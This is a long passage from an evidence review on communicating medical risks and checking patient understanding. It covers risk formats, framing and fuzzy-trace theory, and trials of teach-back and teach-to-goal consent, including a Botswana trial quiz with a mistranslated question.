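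| Absolute risk | "Deaths fall from 5 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000 over ten years" | Screening prevents one death from this cancer for every 1,000 people who attend. |
| Icon array | Two grids of 1,000 figures, with 5 colored in on one and 4 on the other | The grids look almost the same. Very few people die of this cancer, with or without screening. |

All three formats are accurate, but only the relative risk leaves out the starting risk. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people estimate that missing figure. In March 2019, the researchers worked with the BBC to publish two versions of a real news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. One version reported that eating mushrooms more than twice a week lowered the risk by 50%. The other reported that about 9 in 100 people who ate that many had the condition,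 compared with 19 in 100 who ate few. The analysis covered 1,093 readers who took a survey after the story.

Readers of the relative version had to guess the absolute risks. Their median guesses, 17 and 9 in 100, were very close to the true values, but individual guesses were much less accurate. For the higher risk, which was 19 in 100, the median error was 11 points, whereas the median reader of the absolute version recalled the figure exactly. Readers of the absolute version only had to remember a number they had seen, but the comparison is still relevant because writers must choose between giving the number and leaving readers to guess it. Readers rated the absolute version just as interesting and easy to understand as the relative one. About 80% of participants had a degree, so a broader group might have guessed less well.

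The format also changes what people choose. Farmer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 57% of patients would take a medicine when they read its benefit in relative terms, and 15% when they read it in absolute terms. In another study, 94% of doctors who saw a relative reduction in deaths agreed that the drug was effective, compared with 68% of those who saw the same result as a reduction of 2 percentage points. For patients, the figures were 90% and 67%.

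*How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) found 17 comparisons of this kind. In 14 of them, people were more inclined to act after seeing a relative reduction, and the other three showed no significant difference.

In the study of patients and the medicine, only 28% of those who saw both the starting risk and the relative reduction could identify the absolute benefit. An aid should therefore give the risk with and without the treatment, so that patients don't have to multiply.

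Different absolute formats can also leave different impressions. Benda and colleagues report that people worried less about a side effect when they read that it would affect 3 more people in 100, on top of the usual 10, than when they read "13 in 100" beside "10 in 100". People were also less inclined to choose a treatment when they saw how many people must take it for one to benefit. In the invented screening program, 1,000 people must be screened for one to benefit.

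### Icon arrays

An icon array includes the people who aren't affected. If a designer drew only the 5 people who die without screening and the 4 who die with it, one row would be a fifth shorter than the other, and the picture would have much the same effect as the 20% claim. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that pictures showing only the people affected make a difference look larger and increase people's intention to act, compared with pictures that also show everyone unaffected.

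The full array tends to make a risk look smaller than the number alone does. Ancker and colleagues grade this evidence as strong, which seems generous, since five of the twelve findings showed no difference. Showing the array with the number generally didn't change how big the risk seemed.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. Of five findings on adding a full array to numbers, two showed better answers to questions about the risk, two showed no difference, and one showed worse recall. According to Benda and colleagues, graphics do help people calculate the difference between two risks. People also remember an array of human figures better than an array of blocks.

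Participants in the workshops for *Communicating the risk of psychiatric in-patient or enhanced community care in dementia* preferred bar and pie charts to icon arrays, which they often found confusing. In *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, a randomized survey, people were about equally good at picking the larger of two risks whichever graphic they saw. The best reason to use an icon array is that it makes a small risk hard to exaggerate, but a bar chart with an axis that runs to 100% can do much the same.

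### Gain and loss framing

"90 in 100 survive" and "10 in 100 die" state the same fact, one as a gain and the other as a loss. Ancker and colleagues collected eleven findings on good outcomes, such as a vaccine working. In all eleven, the outcome seemed more likely when people were told the chance of success than when they were told the chance of failure. Of the eight findings on bad outcomes, four showed that the outcome seemed more likely when people were told the chance that it would happen, and four showed no effect.

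Framing can change people's impressions without reducing their understanding. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* reports two randomized trials, with biomedical students and with consumers, in which neither framing nor number format affected how well people understood the summaries. Testing people's knowledge could therefore fail to detect the effect of framing.

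The usual remedy is to show both frames, and there is little evidence that this overloads readers. In one experiment on breast cancer treatment, people answered questions better when the arrays highlighted only survival than when they highlighted both survival and death. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they found no significant difference.

### The number and its meaning

One explanation of why people choose differently when given equivalent numbers is fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd. According to the theory, people form two kinds of memory of what they read. Verbatim memory holds the exact words or figures, and gist memory holds what they mean to the person. People can have either without the other, and they rely mainly on gist when they decide.

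The person who scores higher on a quiz about numbers may understand the decision less well. For example, someone who read about the invented screening program might recite "5 in 1,000 and 4 in 1,000" but believe that screening will probably save her life. Another reader might forget the figures but remember that screening helps very few people and leads to needless treatment for a few more.

The theory also explains why framing strongly affects choices between a certain and a risky option. Suppose that 30 patients will die without treatment. Treatment A saves 10 of them for certain, while treatment B has a one-in-three chance of saving all 30 and otherwise saves nobody. The gist is "some live" against "perhaps nobody lives", which favors A. The same outcomes can also be described by deaths. With A, 20 patients die for certain, and with B there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. The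 gist is then "some die" against "perhaps nobody dies", which favors B.

People remember the rough size of a number after forgetting the exact figure. In *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable and Recalled Better When Expressed as Integers*, 93% of participants recalled their risk exactly when it was a whole number, compared with 43% when it had three decimal places. Approximate recall was similar, at 96% and 94%.

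In *How lay people understand and make sense of personalized disease risk information*, eye-tracking and recall data showed that people looked at their risk figures and remembered them to some extent. Yet many interpreted their risk as less severe than medical experts would, and they relied more on their existing beliefs and on information about risk factors than on the figures. This fits the theory, but also shows that an aid doesn't fully control the gist readers take away.

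Explaining what numbers mean may help people who are least comfortable with them. *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* describes work by Hibbard and Peters in which less numerate people understood more and made better decisions when the presentation highlighted what the information meant.

The distinction between gist and verbatim memory affects how to interpret a knowledge score. The question about which women with early breast cancer live longer tests gist, because the right answer, "no difference", is what matters for the choice. A question about how many women in 100 have a complication is closer to a test of verbatim memory, although wide answer bands make it less so. Two aids could raise scores equally even if the people using them end up understanding the decision quite differently.

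### Who writes the aid

To convey gist, an aid's writer has to judge what the numbers mean. The choice between calling one death avoided per 1,000 people "a small benefit" and calling it "a life saved" depends partly on the writer's values, which the reader may not share. Ancker and colleagues describe a study in which labels such as "normal" or "positive" on test results amplified people's reactions in one direction or the other, depending on the label.

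An author can also steer readers using only true statements. A leaflet on the invented program could state that screening reduces deaths by 20% and that only 0.5% of people receive unnecessary treatment. Both figures are correct, but they make the benefit look 40 times as large as the harm. On a common scale, doctors treat five people unnecessarily for each death that screening prevents.

Anecdotes about people who suffered a side effect also make that side effect seem more likely. Benda and colleagues report moderate to strong evidence that anecdotes and information about what others chose affect what people intend to do. The PeaceHealth aid gives two personal stories for each operation, which at least keeps the numbers equal. Order can matter too, as one study found more concern about side effects when the benefits were presented first.

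Well-meant attempts to steer people use the same techniques. *Narrative visualizations* describes a study that showed people the risk of serious side effects from a COVID-19 vaccine as one dot in a million. They became much less concerned and more favorable to vaccination. The picture was accurate and probably corrected an exaggerated fear, but a manufacturer could use the same design to make a rare, serious harm look negligible.

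Writers with a stake in the reader's choice have a reason to present risks in the format that favors the option they prefer. Farmer and colleagues cite an advertisement for a heart drug that promised 42% fewer deaths from heart attacks. The small print showed that the risk fell from 8.5% to 5%. That is a substantial benefit, but a reader who saw only the headline couldn't have known how large it was in absolute terms.

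In *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*, Stacey and Volk (2021) list disclosing conflicts of interest as one of the 11 core areas of the IPDAS standards. But disclosure doesn't change how the risks are presented. Someone who learns that the manufacturer wrote "42% fewer deaths" still needs the death rates themselves, 8.5% and 5%.

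## Controlled trials of teach-back

The usual explanation of why teach-back might work is that it lets the clinician find out what a particular patient has misunderstood, which a leaflet can't do. Often neither person in the conversation notices the misunderstanding. Seely, Higgs and Nigh (2022), in *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, describe a study in which most patients had misunderstood some part of their discharge instructions, and most of those patients didn't know it. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a Romanian study, likewise found a gap between how well patients thought they had understood and how well they did when tested.

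Teach-back could also work by strengthening memory. In experiments, people who try to recall a passage usually remember more of it several days later than people who spend the same time rereading it, even if nobody corrects them. Teach-back might therefore also help patients who get everything right the first time. Another possibility is that teach-back helps because patients spend longer on the subject.

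If teach-back works by correcting errors, it should help straight away, and mainly with the facts the patient first got wrong. If it works by giving her practice at recall, it should also help with facts she got right, and the benefit should show mainly after some days. To separate the two effects, researchers could randomize patients to three groups and spend the same time with each. One group would hear the explanation twice, another would repeat it back without correction, and the last would repeat it back and have any errors corrected. If the uncorrected group later remembered more than the group that only listened, recall itself would be helping. Any further gain in the corrected group would come from fixing errors.

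The closest match to this design is a very small randomized trial from 2004 by Eyler and colleagues, which Nishimura and colleagues include in their review. Staff read consent information aloud to people with mental illness and stopped to ask scripted questions. They gave some participants the answer immediately and waited for others to answer first. Average scores were 68% and 67%, compared with 57% for the ordinary consent procedure. Having to answer made no visible difference, which suggests that the extra explanation raised the scores. But the two comparisons with ordinary consent included only 24 and 32 people, far too few to rule out a useful effect of recall.

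### A trial at seven Veterans hospitals

The largest trial of teach-back for consent appears to be one run at seven US Veterans hospitals between 2006 and 2008. *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010) reports the main results. The researchers randomized 575 patients scheduled for one of four operations: gallbladder removal, prostate removal, hip replacement or the clearing of a blocked artery in the neck.

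Patients in both groups gave consent through the hospitals' own software, iMedConsent. In the repeat-back group, when a patient was ready to sign, an extra dialog prompted the clinician to ask the patient to repeat back the key information. The clinician could then explain again whatever the patient had missed. *Patient perceptions of surgical informed consent* (Prochazka, Fink and colleagues, 2014) reports that these patients couldn't sign until they had expressed the key elements satisfactorily.

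Immediately afterwards, all the patients answered a questionnaire of 23 to 26 items about their operation. The average score was 71.4% with repeat back and 68.2% without it. The 3.2-point difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03) but amounts to less than one extra correct answer. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.3 to 6 points, so the true effect could be close to zero and is unlikely to be large. Clinicians spent 2.6 minutes longer obtaining consent with repeat back.

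The gain was largest for the operation on the neck artery, where patients scored 73.4% with teach-back and 67.7% without it. When researchers look at four operations separately, one will usually stand out by chance, so this result may not mean that teach-back helps more with some procedures.

The comparison group already had a good deal of help from the iMedConsent software. The trial's registry entry, VA Office of Research and Development's *Benefits of 'Repeat Back' Protocols Within A Computer-Based Informed Consent Program*, describes iMedConsent as including extensive patient education materials. The software also standardizes risk information and guides the clinician through the consent process. The 3.2 points are therefore the gain from adding repeat back to a thorough explanation. Repeat back might add more when a surgeon improvises the explanation and leaves things out, because patients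 will probably have more errors to correct.

The scores fit this reading. The comparison group scored 68.2%, about the average in the Cochrane review for people who had used a decision aid, although the tests were different.

Every patient in the repeat-back group was supposed to satisfy a clinician before signing, yet on average they got nearly three in ten questions wrong a short time later. The clinician asked about a few key elements and the questionnaire covered more, which probably explains much of the gap. Some clinicians may also have accepted weak answers, since they decided what counted as satisfactory. A record that someone passed a teach-back check therefore doesn't show that they understood the whole proposal.

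Patients and clinicians knew which group they were in, and 73 of the 575 patients didn't complete the study. Those enrolled were 92% men and had an average age of about 62. The immediate test can show whether errors were corrected, but not whether patients remembered more by the day of the operation.

### Three out of three, and one out of three

Two reviews of consent seem to disagree about teach-back. *Interventions to Improve Patient Comprehension in Informed Consent* (Glaser, Nouri and colleagues, 2020) covered 52 controlled trials published between 2008 and 2018. It left out aids for choosing between several options and covered only consent to a single procedure that a doctor had recommended, which the Cochrane review excluded.

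All three interventions that used teach-back or testing with feedback significantly improved comprehension, compared with 11 of 13 interactive digital interventions, 15 of 27 audiovisual ones and 6 of 14 written ones. However, in a review of consent to research, Nishimura and colleagues found that only one of three test-and-feedback interventions improved comprehension.

One of the three successes is the Veterans trial. Another, on spinal injections, did not allocate patients randomly, and Glaser and colleagues rated its risk of bias as high. The third is a randomized trial by Kesänen and colleagues of 100 Finnish patients awaiting surgery for spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. All of them had the usual preparation of written material and a talk with a surgeon and a nurse. Half then took a knowledge test and received a corrected copy, and a nurse telephoned them to go over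 what they didn't know. When they came in for surgery, this group averaged 21.6 correct answers out of 27, compared with 15.4 in the other group.

The table lists the two successful randomized trials alongside the three interventions in the review by Nishimura and colleagues. The repeated quiz from 1983 is the early form of teach-to-goal.

| Randomized comparison | People | Comparison group | Teach-back or test and feedback | Difference | How the review counted it |
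|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans surgery, 2010 | 575 | 68.2% | 71.4% | +3.2 points | Success |
| Eyler, patient answers first, 2004 | 32 | 57% | 67% | +10 points | Failure |
| Eyler, staff answer at once, 2004 | 24 | 57% | 68% | +11 points | Failure |
| Repeated quiz, 1983 | 100 | 69% | 89% | +20 points | Success |
| Finnish spinal surgery, 2016 | 100 | 57% | 80% | +23 points | Success |

A count of significant results depends heavily on how large the trials were. By that count, the smallest gain in the table is a success and two gains three times as large are failures. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 12 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 17 points to be statistically significant. With groups as large as those in the Veterans trial, a little over 3 points is enough.

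Counting how many interventions worked also does not distinguish a gain of 3.2 points from a gain of 23. A hospital manager who read only that all three interventions worked couldn't tell whether to expect one more correct answer or six.

Three successes in three trials are also weak evidence that teach-back is better than other methods. Across all the categories in the review by Glaser and colleagues, 37 of 60 interventions (62%) succeeded. If teach-back had the same success rate, three trials would all succeed about one time in four.

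Glaser and colleagues also grouped the interventions by whether they were interactive and whether they tested understanding. All eight interactive interventions with a test succeeded, as did seven of the nine interactive ones without a test and 23 of the 43 that weren't interactive. This is somewhat better evidence for testing, but it compares different trials with different patients and questionnaires. No trial was at low risk of bias, and 42 of the 52 used a comprehension test that nobody had validated. The reviewers didn't calculate an average effect because the tests varied too much.

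In the review by Nishimura and colleagues, extended discussions had a higher success rate than improved consent forms (50% compared with 41%), but the forms had a much larger average effect (1.73 standard deviations compared with 0.53). The 1.73 figure is hard to believe, since most of the improved forms raised scores by less than ten points. The reviewers didn't pool the test-and-feedback trials.

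It is less clear why the Finnish patients gained so much more than the veterans. They started lower, and about three-quarters of them hadn't completed high school. Their intervention was also more demanding. The three interventions added 2.3, 2.6 and 21 minutes of staff time, and the 21 minutes were presumably for the nurse's telephone call. The Finnish patients also had a corrected test to study. If the later test repeated its questions, some of the 23 points may reflect learning the answers rather than understanding the operation.

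Outside consent, the results look more favorable, though the studies vary in quality. Talevski and colleagues found 20 studies of teach-back, nine of them randomized trials, in settings from nursing homes to a telephone helpline. They judged teach-back effective in 19, but rated the quality of only four studies as strong, with nine moderate and seven weak.

The studies counted as "effective" measured many different outcomes. One of the four strong studies measured happiness in women with breast cancer, and others measured anxiety or quality of life. In the breast cancer study, the researcher taught the women in 8 to 11 sessions of up to two hours each, so any benefit may have come from the many hours of teaching and company. The reviewers also marked two results from the helpline trial as increases in their table, although both had p-values of 0.06. The figure of 19 out of 20 is therefore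 weak evidence of how much teach-back improves understanding.

### Discharge from the emergency department

Patients leaving an emergency department have to remember what was wrong, what to do at home and which symptoms mean they should return. Researchers have compared discharge with and without teach-back fairly directly in emergency departments.

The strongest study is a randomized trial by Griffey and colleagues (2015) of 408 patients with low health literacy, meaning they had difficulty using written or spoken health information. Nurses gave discharge instructions either in the standard way or with teach-back. Talevski and colleagues report that patients in the teach-back group understood their medications, self-care and follow-up instructions better. The two groups did not differ significantly in the other areas tested.

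Slater and colleagues (2017) found that patients recalled 82.1% of their discharge instructions with teach-back and 70.0% without it. Their study of 209 patients wasn't randomized, and Talevski and colleagues rated it as weak.

Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, ran a before-and-after study at a Dutch hospital. From June to November 2018, they observed 239 patients who were discharged as usual. They then trained the nurses, and until January 2019 a nurse went through teach-back with each of another 244 patients after the doctor had left. A researcher asked every patient about their diagnosis, treatment, follow-up appointments and reasons to come back, and scored each of the four answers from 1 (no understanding) to 4 (complete understanding).

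| | Ordinary discharge | With teach-back |
|---|---|---|
| Average score at discharge, out of 4 | 3.72 | 3.95 |
| Incomplete understanding in at least one area, at discharge | 49.0% | 11.9% |
| The same, two to four days later | 53.1% | 34.1% |

The first two rows describe the same answers. The average score rose by only 6%, but the share of patients with a gap in their understanding fell by three-quarters. Most patients already scored close to 4, so a small correction was often enough to close the gap. The second row matters more if a single error can do harm, such as not knowing which symptoms are dangerous. On that question, 41.3% of patients had a gap after an ordinary discharge and 8.1% after teach-back.

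The 11.9% figure probably makes teach-back look more effective than it is. The researcher asked about the same four areas the nurse had just gone through, so patients were answering for the second time within minutes. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Hospitalization and Post-Discharge Needs* describes a study with even closer overlap, in which doctors carried out the teach-back together with the final assessment. In the Dutch study, the telephone follow-up is the fairer test, and by then the gap between the groups had shrunk from 37 percentage points to 19.

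The groups also differed in other ways. About 68% of ordinary discharges took place at the busiest time of day, compared with 44% of teach-back discharges. The researchers adjusted for this in a further analysis, but the person scoring the answers knew which patients had received teach-back.

Teach-back added an average of 1 minute 39 seconds to a discharge conversation of 3 minutes 11 seconds. That is short enough that time alone seems a poor explanation for how seldom clinicians use it.

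Teach-back checks only whether a patient has understood what the clinician chose to explain, so a patient can pass without having heard something important. In this study, doctors told only 63% of patients which symptoms meant they should return. The researchers didn't ask the other patients about this, so the results don't count them as having a gap in understanding.

### New evidence from 2025 and 2026

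The most relevant recent analysis is a meta-analysis by Vick and colleagues (2026) of randomized trials with adult patients and their caregivers. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) summarizes its findings. Teach-back had no consistent effect on knowledge, although people became more confident in managing their health and followed recommended behavior more closely. The certainty of this evidence was low to very low. These results are much less favorable than 19 out of 20, which may be partly because the meta-analysis included only randomized trials.

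Şenol and colleagues reviewed nine randomized trials with 1,299 participants, mostly parents. The best evidence, which they rated moderate in certainty, was that parents measured children's medicines more accurately after teach-back. In one trial of 198 families, researchers watched parents prepare a dose at home two or three days after leaving the hospital. This is a more demanding test than a quiz, because a parent who can recite the dose may still fill the syringe to the wrong line. But the parents had also received picture-based instructions and a demonstration, so the trial can't show how much teach-back contributed.

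Only a few studies isolate the effect of teach-back by giving both groups the same teaching. In one of the nine trials, 85 caregivers of young children received counseling, with a visual aid, on how much fluoride toothpaste to use. About half also had teach-back, but they did not come significantly closer to the right amount than the others. The task was simple, and the visual aid may have left few errors for teach-back to correct.

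Another trial randomized 60 children with diabetes and their mothers to teach-back, multimedia lessons or routine education. Long-term blood sugar (HbA1c) fell by 2.9 percentage points with both teach-back and the multimedia lessons. Şenol and colleagues doubt the result because that fall is implausibly large for such brief teaching.

These results, like the 3.2 points in the Veterans trial, suggest that teach-back adds less when the explanation is already good. But Griffey and colleagues found improvements with teach-back in three areas among patients who all received discharge instructions.

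A newer study reports a larger effect but has a weaker design. *The impact of nursing intervention based on teach-back method on self-management behavior* (Zeng, Li and Liu, 2026) is a retrospective study of 210 patients in China who had surgery for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Eight weeks after the operation, 55% of patients in the teach-back group had fully mastered the health information, compared with 40% of those given routine nursing. With 105 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 2 to 29 percentage points.

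The patients weren't randomized. Those treated before March 2022 formed the routine group and those treated later formed the teach-back group, so any other change at the hospital could have contributed to the difference. The later patients also had a specially trained team of six nurses, new brochures and visual aids. Zeng and colleagues call the study retrospective and say it needed no patient consent, yet they report excluding eight people who declined to take part. The difference is worth testing in a randomized trial, but it isn't good evidence of what teach-back achieves by itself.

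### How long the gain lasts

Kandula and colleagues (2011) gave 171 people with type 2 diabetes an educational program, with teach-back for some of them. According to Talevski and colleagues, those who had teach-back recalled more immediately afterwards but had retained no more than the others two weeks later. If practice at recall is an important part of how teach-back works, its advantage should have lasted or even grown. However, the study wasn't randomized, and Talevski and colleagues rated it as weak.

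In the Dutch emergency department, part of the advantage of teach-back lasted two to four days. Recall practice probably doesn't explain most of it, because patients in the comparison group also had to recall the information when the researcher questioned them at discharge, but without a nurse to correct them. This suggests that the advantage came mainly from correcting errors, though the teach-back patients had one more round of practice and the study wasn't randomized.

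Other studies found longer-lasting gains. The Finnish surgical patients still averaged 75% after six months, compared with 54% in the other group. But they had received a corrected copy of their test and may have gone back to it. In a randomized trial of 83 Iranian patients with diabetes, which Talevski and colleagues rated as moderate in quality, the teach-back group still knew more after six weeks. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease*, a review, describes two studies of heart patients in which knowledge gains remained after about three months.

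So teach-back can be part of a program with lasting effects. These studies can't show whether recalling the information made the effects last, because the patients also received more teaching or written material. Testing that would still require something like the three-group trial.

### How patients react to being tested

In *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions*, Gorlick, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 papers, seven of which examined teach-back. They conclude that teach-back improved comprehension and recall but lowered satisfaction, and patients in one study found it "condescending". They worry that annoyed patients may be less likely to follow the instructions, even if they remember them well.

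Gorlick and colleagues don't say how much satisfaction fell, and the two large randomized trials found no fall. Griffey and colleagues found no difference in satisfaction among their emergency patients. In the Veterans trial, 90% of patients in the repeat-back group strongly agreed that they were satisfied with the consent process, compared with 87% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Glaser and colleagues report that neither the Veterans trial nor the trial of spinal injections found any difference in anxiety.

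The veterans also answered six other questions about the process, and the groups differed on only one. With repeat back, 80% strongly agreed that they had received the right amount of information about alternatives to surgery, compared with 69% without it. One significant result in seven (p = 0.01) could be due to chance, but clinicians may also tend to rush through the alternatives and go back to them when prompted. Researchers often neglect the alternatives too, as only 16 of the 52 studies that Glaser and colleagues reviewed tested whether patients understood them.

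The wording of the request may affect how patients take it. Seely and colleagues recommend starting with a sentence such as "I want to make sure I explained correctly", which presents the request as a check on the clinician's explanation. *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, a small proof-of-concept study, used a similar script for gallbladder surgery. In the comparison group, the clinician finished by inviting questions and then asked for consent. In the teach-back group, the clinician first asked the patient to describe the risks, benefits and alternatives.

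Seely and colleagues say only that such an opening may reduce stigma. To test this, researchers would have to randomize patients to teach-back with or without the opening, then ask whether they had felt judged.

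## Repeating the explanation until the person passes a test

In the Veterans trial, clinicians decided when a patient's answers were good enough. Teach-to-goal replaces that judgment with a fixed list of questions and a pass mark. Researchers use it to get consent for studies, where they can turn away anyone who doesn't pass.

### How the procedure works

A typical version appears in *Engaging English- and Spanish-speaking older adults with and without possible cognitive impairment*, the protocol for a study of advance care planning (deciding ahead of time what medical care one would want). The consent form is in large type and written below a sixth-grade reading level (about age 11). Staff read it aloud word for word, leave time for questions, and then ask the person four questions about the study. If the person gets one wrong, staff explain that point again and check again until the person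 understands.

Researchers also need a rule for people who keep getting answers wrong. In *The advance care planning PREPARE study among older Veterans*, a person who fails three times can't take part. *Protocol for combined N-of-1 trials to assess cerebellar neurostimulation for movement disorders* covers children and young adults with cerebral palsy. If someone can't show understanding after several attempts, the researchers seek consent from a surrogate, a person who can decide on their behalf. Doctors couldn't simply apply the PREPARE study's rule to ordinary treatment, because a patient who fails a test about an operation may still need the operation.

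### Two studies of older people

Sudore and colleagues (2006), in *Use of a modified informed consent process among vulnerable patients*, used teach-to-goal with 204 people aged 50 or over who were joining a trial of better forms for advance directives, which record a person's wishes about future care. Their average age was 61, and 40% had limited literacy. Staff read out a consent form written at a sixth-grade level and asked seven questions. Only 28% of participants answered all seven correctly the first time, but this rose to 80% after a second pass and eventually to 98%.

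The first figure sounds worse than it is, because a single mistake was enough to fail. If everyone had about an 83% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, about 28% of people would get all seven right. The share of people with "complete" understanding therefore depends partly on how many questions the researchers ask.

Teach-to-goal brought nearly everyone to the same score, but some people needed more teaching than others. People with lower literacy and Black participants needed more passes through the explanation, even after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. People whose main language wasn't English also needed more, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment.

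The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the repeated explanation helped. Some people might have corrected themselves just by hearing the questions again. PubMed, a database of medical research, labels the study a randomized trial, but the paper describes one consent process for everyone. The 98% also covers only people who engaged in the consent process, so it may leave out anyone who lost patience.

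Few randomized trials have tested this method. Nishimura and colleagues report that in a 1983 trial by Taub and colleagues, average scores were 89% with a repeated quiz and 69% without it. That 20-point gain is well above the average of about 12 points for decision aids. But if the 89% comes from the last attempt at a quiz people had already taken, part of the gain is due to practice with those questions.

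### People in jail

*“Teach-to-Goal” to Better Assess Informed Consent Comprehension among Incarcerated Clinical Research Participants* (Ahalt, Sudore and colleagues, 2017) argues that researchers in jails and prisons should routinely test whether participants have understood. Many people there left school early, read poorly, or have a mental illness or brain injury. A researcher reading from a script may also miss early dementia. Yet US federal rules on research with prisoners don't require researchers to check participants' understanding.

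The article reports a study of older people in jail, whose average age was 59. Trained staff read out a form written at a fifth-grade level, with no time limit, and asked nine questions about the study and participants' rights. Of the 129 people who wanted to join, 59 (46%) got all nine right at the first attempt. Another 57 needed two attempts and nine needed three. The researchers excluded the remaining four, who never got all nine right.

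Those four people had been ready to sign. Without the test, the researchers would have enrolled them and recorded their consent as informed. But excluding them may have left people with dementia underrepresented in a study of older prisoners' health. Ahalt and colleagues suggest that researchers consider surrogates if many people fail the test.

Consent must be voluntary as well as informed. A quiz can test whether prisoners know they have the right to refuse, but even a perfect score doesn't show that they felt free to do so.

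### Repeated quizzes in a Botswana tuberculosis trial

A trial in Botswana tested people again long after they had passed. Between 2004 and 2009, researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Botswana's health ministry compared six months and 36 months of treatment with isoniazid, a drug that helps prevent tuberculosis, in adults with HIV. They used a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient, to keep participants and staff from knowing who was in which group.

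After the consent discussion, applicants marked 20 statements as true or false, in either English or Setswana, the mother tongue of more than 90% of participants. They needed 16 correct answers to join. If they failed, nurses discussed the study further with them and they could try once more. Twenty-five people failed twice and couldn't take part. From December 2006, participants took the quiz again every six months. Those who failed these later quizzes stayed in the study, and nurses went over the relevant information with them.

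*Repeated Assessments of Informed Consent Comprehension among HIV-Infected Participants* (Chaisson, Kass and colleagues, 2011) analyzed 5,555 of these quizzes from 1,835 participants. At enrollment, 80% passed on the first attempt. Some people took the next quiz six months later and others after about two years, and 63% passed it. Pass rates on the following two quizzes were 72% and 76%.

This standard was looser than the one in the jail study, because people could pass with four wrong answers. An applicant could pass without knowing what a placebo was, that nobody would tell her whether she was taking one, that the drug might harm her liver, or that she could leave the study.

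Guessing also helped some people pass. Someone who guessed all 20 answers would have less than a 1% chance of reaching 16, but someone who knew 12 and guessed the other eight would have a 64% chance. A second attempt would raise that person's overall chance of passing to 87%, even if they had learned nothing in between.

The table shows the share of participants who answered some of the questions correctly at enrollment.

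| What the statement covered | English | Setswana |
|---|---|---|
| The study would last three years | 97% | 96% |
| The drug might cause nausea | 90% | 87% |
| Staff would test participants' blood for liver damage from the drug | 89% | 93% |
| Participants could leave at any time | 77% | 76% |
| A placebo is a sugar pill | 78% | 82% |
| Whether participants would know they were taking a sugar pill | 64% | 65% |
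| The drug carried a very small chance of liver damage | 81% | 45% |

Chaisson and colleagues conclude that participants mostly understood the trial's purpose and procedures but had difficulty with placebos, randomization and risks. The difficulty with placebos is clear, since about a third of participants thought they would know whether they were taking one. But none of the 20 statements in the quiz is about randomization itself, so the quiz didn't measure how many people understood it. Most of the poor result on risks at enrollment comes from a faulty question about liver damage.

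### The mistranslated question

The English statement was that the medicine had a very small chance of damaging the liver, so the correct answer was "true". The Setswana version meant "This medication will help protect my liver", which made the correct answer "false". The researchers discovered the mistake only when they analyzed the quizzes and asked eight people fluent in both languages to check the wording. All eight agreed on what it meant. Until then, the answer key had listed "true" for both versions, so applicants who correctly answered "false" in Setswana were marked wrong.

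The percentages in the table use the corrected key. Of the Setswana answers, 45% were right, slightly fewer than random guessing would produce. Yet 93% of the same group agreed that staff would test their blood for liver damage from the drug. Since 54% marked the protective statement as true, at least 47% agreed with both statements. The two don't strictly contradict each other, but someone who clearly understood the risk would be unlikely to accept both. Many people probably remembered hearing about the liver and marked the statement as true.

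A test like this measures how closely people's answers match the test writer's. A match is good evidence of understanding only if the writer has the facts right and both of them understand the question the same way, which they may not do even if they share a language. One statement in the quiz was that there was almost no chance of anyone finding out that the participant had HIV. Most people agreed at enrollment, which the answer key counted as correct, but fewer agreed on the next two quizzes. Some may have had good reason to doubt the statement after visiting a trial clinic every month.

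The quiz had other translation problems. Five of the eight translators read the Setswana phrase for "sugar pill" as "diabetes pill", because Setswana uses the same everyday word for sugar and diabetes. But at enrollment, people who took the quiz in English did no better on the placebo questions, so the translation probably wasn't the main difficulty.

When a test decides who may take part, an error in the answer key can also affect who gets a second explanation. Chaisson and colleagues report that 342 people failed at first and passed on their second attempt, but their data include only 96 second-attempt quizzes. Some records may be missing. Or some of the 342 may have passed at the time and fallen below 16 only when the researchers corrected the key. If so, nobody explained the study to them again before they enrolled.

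### How much people forget

Everyone in the Botswana trial had to pass the quiz to enroll, so the 63% pass rate on the next quiz means more than a third no longer met a standard they had met before. But some of the decline was due to language rather than memory. At enrollment, 47% of participants took the quiz in Setswana, compared with about three-quarters of the later quizzes, and pass rates in that language were lower from the start. By a rough calculation, this shift could account for about five of the 17 percentage points between 80% and 63%.

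Pass rates also varied less with the time since the last quiz than would be expected if people were simply forgetting. They were 69% after up to six months, 65% after seven to 12 months and 61% after 13 to 18 months, then rose again for longer gaps. None of these differences was statistically significant. People may have done better on later quizzes because repetition helped, but Chaisson and colleagues point out that those who understood the trial better may also have been more likely to stay in it.

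People forgot some facts and learned others. According to a rough conversion of the paper's odds ratios, the share who knew that the drug might cause nausea fell from 89% at enrollment to about 70% on the next quiz, while the share who knew they had to give a urine sample at every visit rose from 81% to about 94%. Taking part taught people the routine but didn't remind them of side effects they hadn't had. Some may also have marked the nausea statement as false because the pills had never made them sick.

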